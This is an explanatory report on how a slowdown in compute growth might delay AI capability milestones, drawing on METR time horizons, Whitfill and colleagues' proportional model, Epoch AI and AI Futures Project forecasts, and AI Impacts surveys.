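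A single slope roughly fit the data. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute, it explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. But the lines flattened at the highest levels of compute. One reason may be that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same data, so the largest model had relatively little data for its size. After a correction for that imbalance, the single slope explained 95%.

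This is limited support, because most of the horizons were converted from benchmark scores, and for Llama the team ran METR's own tasks less carefully than METR usually does. Other theories also predict a straight line. The test doesn't address the more controversial assumption that algorithmic research depends on experiment compute alone, because algorithms don't change within a model family.

The forecast combines this rule with OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and assumes chips keep improving at their 2018–2025 rate. AI systems would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks about seven years later than on the old trend.

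Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown. Suppose the growth rate halves at the start of 2028. A milestone that was due one year after that would arrive one year late, and one that was due four years after would arrive four years late. Models can complete longer tasks at 50% reliability than at 80%, so they reach a given task length later at 80% reliability, and a slowdown delays that milestone more.

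When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, as the flattening lines suggest it does, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability lengthened from two years to seven. Adding human researchers as a second input made little difference. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If compute had been growing 5× a year and stopped growing completely, the same formula would leave horizons growing at an eighth of their old rate.

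The model probably overstates how abruptly algorithmic progress would slow. Efficiency growth takes time to adjust to a new rate of compute growth, and Whitfill and colleagues ignore this delay because it lasts only months when compute grows quickly. With λ = 1 and experiment compute growing 4× a year, half the adjustment takes about six months. At 1.4× a year it takes about two years, so algorithmic progress would slow only gradually after budgets stopped growing.

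Developers could also partly offset the slowdown by giving training runs a larger share of their chips, but this would be a one-time gain. In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues put training at a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. With their figure of 0.95 for the return to research, the best split in the model would be about half training and half experiments. Switching to that split would multiply training compute by five and cut experiment compute by nearly half, for a net gain in effective compute of less than 3×. If effective compute grows 15× a year, that is about five months of progress.

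### Capabilities sped up without faster chip growth

Time horizons began growing faster around the time compute growth settled down. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, uses a recent doubling time of about four months. It notes that progress on other benchmarks also sped up.

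Growth in the supply of chips did not speed up after the surge of 2023. According to Epoch AI, companies installed 2.7 times as much new capacity in 2025 as in 2024, and the world's stock about tripled.

OpenAI's progress, though, should be compared with the growth of its own computing power rather than the world's total. Its computing power grew about 4× a year as its share of the world's chips rose. Earlier, OpenAI's horizons and research compute had grown at nearly the same rate. Under the proportional rule, horizons should double every six months if compute grows 4× a year. Doubling every four months would require compute to grow 8× a year. Growth in OpenAI's share therefore explains about one month of the three-month fall in doubling time, from seven months to four.

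This comparison is rough because the 4× figure includes chips that serve customers, and research compute may have grown faster or slower than the total. But research compute would have had to grow twice as fast as the total to close the gap.

So the model did not predict an acceleration. Kokotajlo's preferred explanation is that developers began to scale up reinforcement learning in 2024, when it was still a small part of training. In December 2025 he expected growth to fall towards its long-run average soon, once reinforcement learning made up most of training compute. If he is right, the proportional rule fails while developers are moving compute to a more productive use, then works again.

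Progress hadn't fallen back to a slower pace by September 2026. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about as fast between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra as it had during the preceding period of faster progress. Time horizons can't show whether progress has slowed, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours and the best models have reached that length. AI assistance with research may also have contributed to the faster pace.

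This evidence doesn't show that a slowdown in compute would be harmless. Progress sped up while leading developers' compute was roughly quadrupling each year, so nobody has seen what happens when that growth stops. In the scenario based on OpenAI's spending, compute growth doesn't slow before 2028, so there is no earlier slowdown to test.

A milder slowdown may test the proportional rule sooner. OpenAI expects to have data centre capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, OpenAI's capacity would grow 2.5× a year instead of 3×. Under the proportional rule, horizon growth would then be about 13% slower, which would be hard to tell apart from measurement error.

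The faster pace also makes the forecast delay for one-month tasks look too long. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 3.4 more doublings from 16 hours. Models would get there in mid-2027 at one doubling every four months, or in early 2028 at the old rate of one every seven months. Both dates fall before or near the start of the projected slowdown, so there would be little delay. The ability to do tasks that take people a year would still be delayed if the forecasting model is right about compute.

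### What forecasters assume about algorithms

Forecasters largely agree that leading developers can't keep expanding their compute at the current rate forever, but they disagree about whether algorithms would keep improving without that expansion. Past data fit both views because compute and algorithmic efficiency have risen together.

An older interactive forecast from Epoch AI assumes that efficiency grows at a set baseline rate until it nears a cap, regardless of investment. In such a model, a compute slowdown doesn't slow efficiency gains, so the only loss is the missing compute, as in the more optimistic column of the scenario table.

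Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, expect a larger effect. They think longer construction times would first slow the growth of a developer's total compute. Developers would then run fewer or smaller experiments, making new methods harder to discover. Training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of the chips, so the slowdown would affect research before it affected the size of the largest models. Edelman and Ho don't estimate how much slower progress would be.

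Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment as one of the most likely reasons for compute growth to depart from its trend before 2030. Even if compute growth slowed, progress probably wouldn't stop, according to Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter, partly because researchers can still train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

A slowdown can also begin without any change in chip production. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25× a year and the leading company's share would grow 1.5×, so the company's compute would grow 3.4×. Once its share stopped rising, its compute would grow only 2.25× a year. In a proportional model, that alone would make progress a third slower. With Epoch AI's more recent figures of 4× for the leaders and 3× for the world, progress would be a fifth slower.

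The AI Futures Project models algorithmic progress as depending on compute, people and automated research together. Its median date for a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms a company's best programmers at far greater speed, moved from January 2027 in its earlier model to December 2031 in the December 2025 version. About one year of the five-year difference comes from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and another year comes from adding experiment compute as an input. Smaller estimated effects from early automation account for two years, and changes to other estimates account for the remaining year.

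A compute slowdown has a smaller effect in this forecast than in Whitfill and colleagues' model, partly because most of the progress in its simulations comes from software and because AI systems eventually take over the research. After that, the effect depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the median case, improvements in taste alone can't sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, so growth in compute still matters a great deal. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, and a fixed stock of chips would limit progress much less. The forecasters describe many of their inputs as intuitive guesses.

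In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. One reason he thinks it could take longer is a worldwide compute bottleneck around 2028. The bottleneck would cause more delay than he expects if algorithmic progress depends on compute more than he assumes, which is a disputed point. The philosopher Toby Ord is more confident of a slowdown. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

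AI researchers as a group seem to think that every input matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, asked them to imagine the past decade with only half as much of one of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and less research effort or algorithmic progress the least. Because they considered all five important, AI Impacts takes the results as evidence against the idea that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

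The wording may explain part of the ranking. AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine half as much funding, but for computing costs it asked about a fall half as large on a logarithmic scale. If price-performance improved 1.4× a year for ten years, the total gain would be 29×, and half of that on a logarithmic scale is 5.4×. Hardware would therefore be more than five times as expensive as it otherwise would have been. Many respondents also answered exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

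Wording strongly affects this group's other forecasts too. In the next round of the survey, from December 2024, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).
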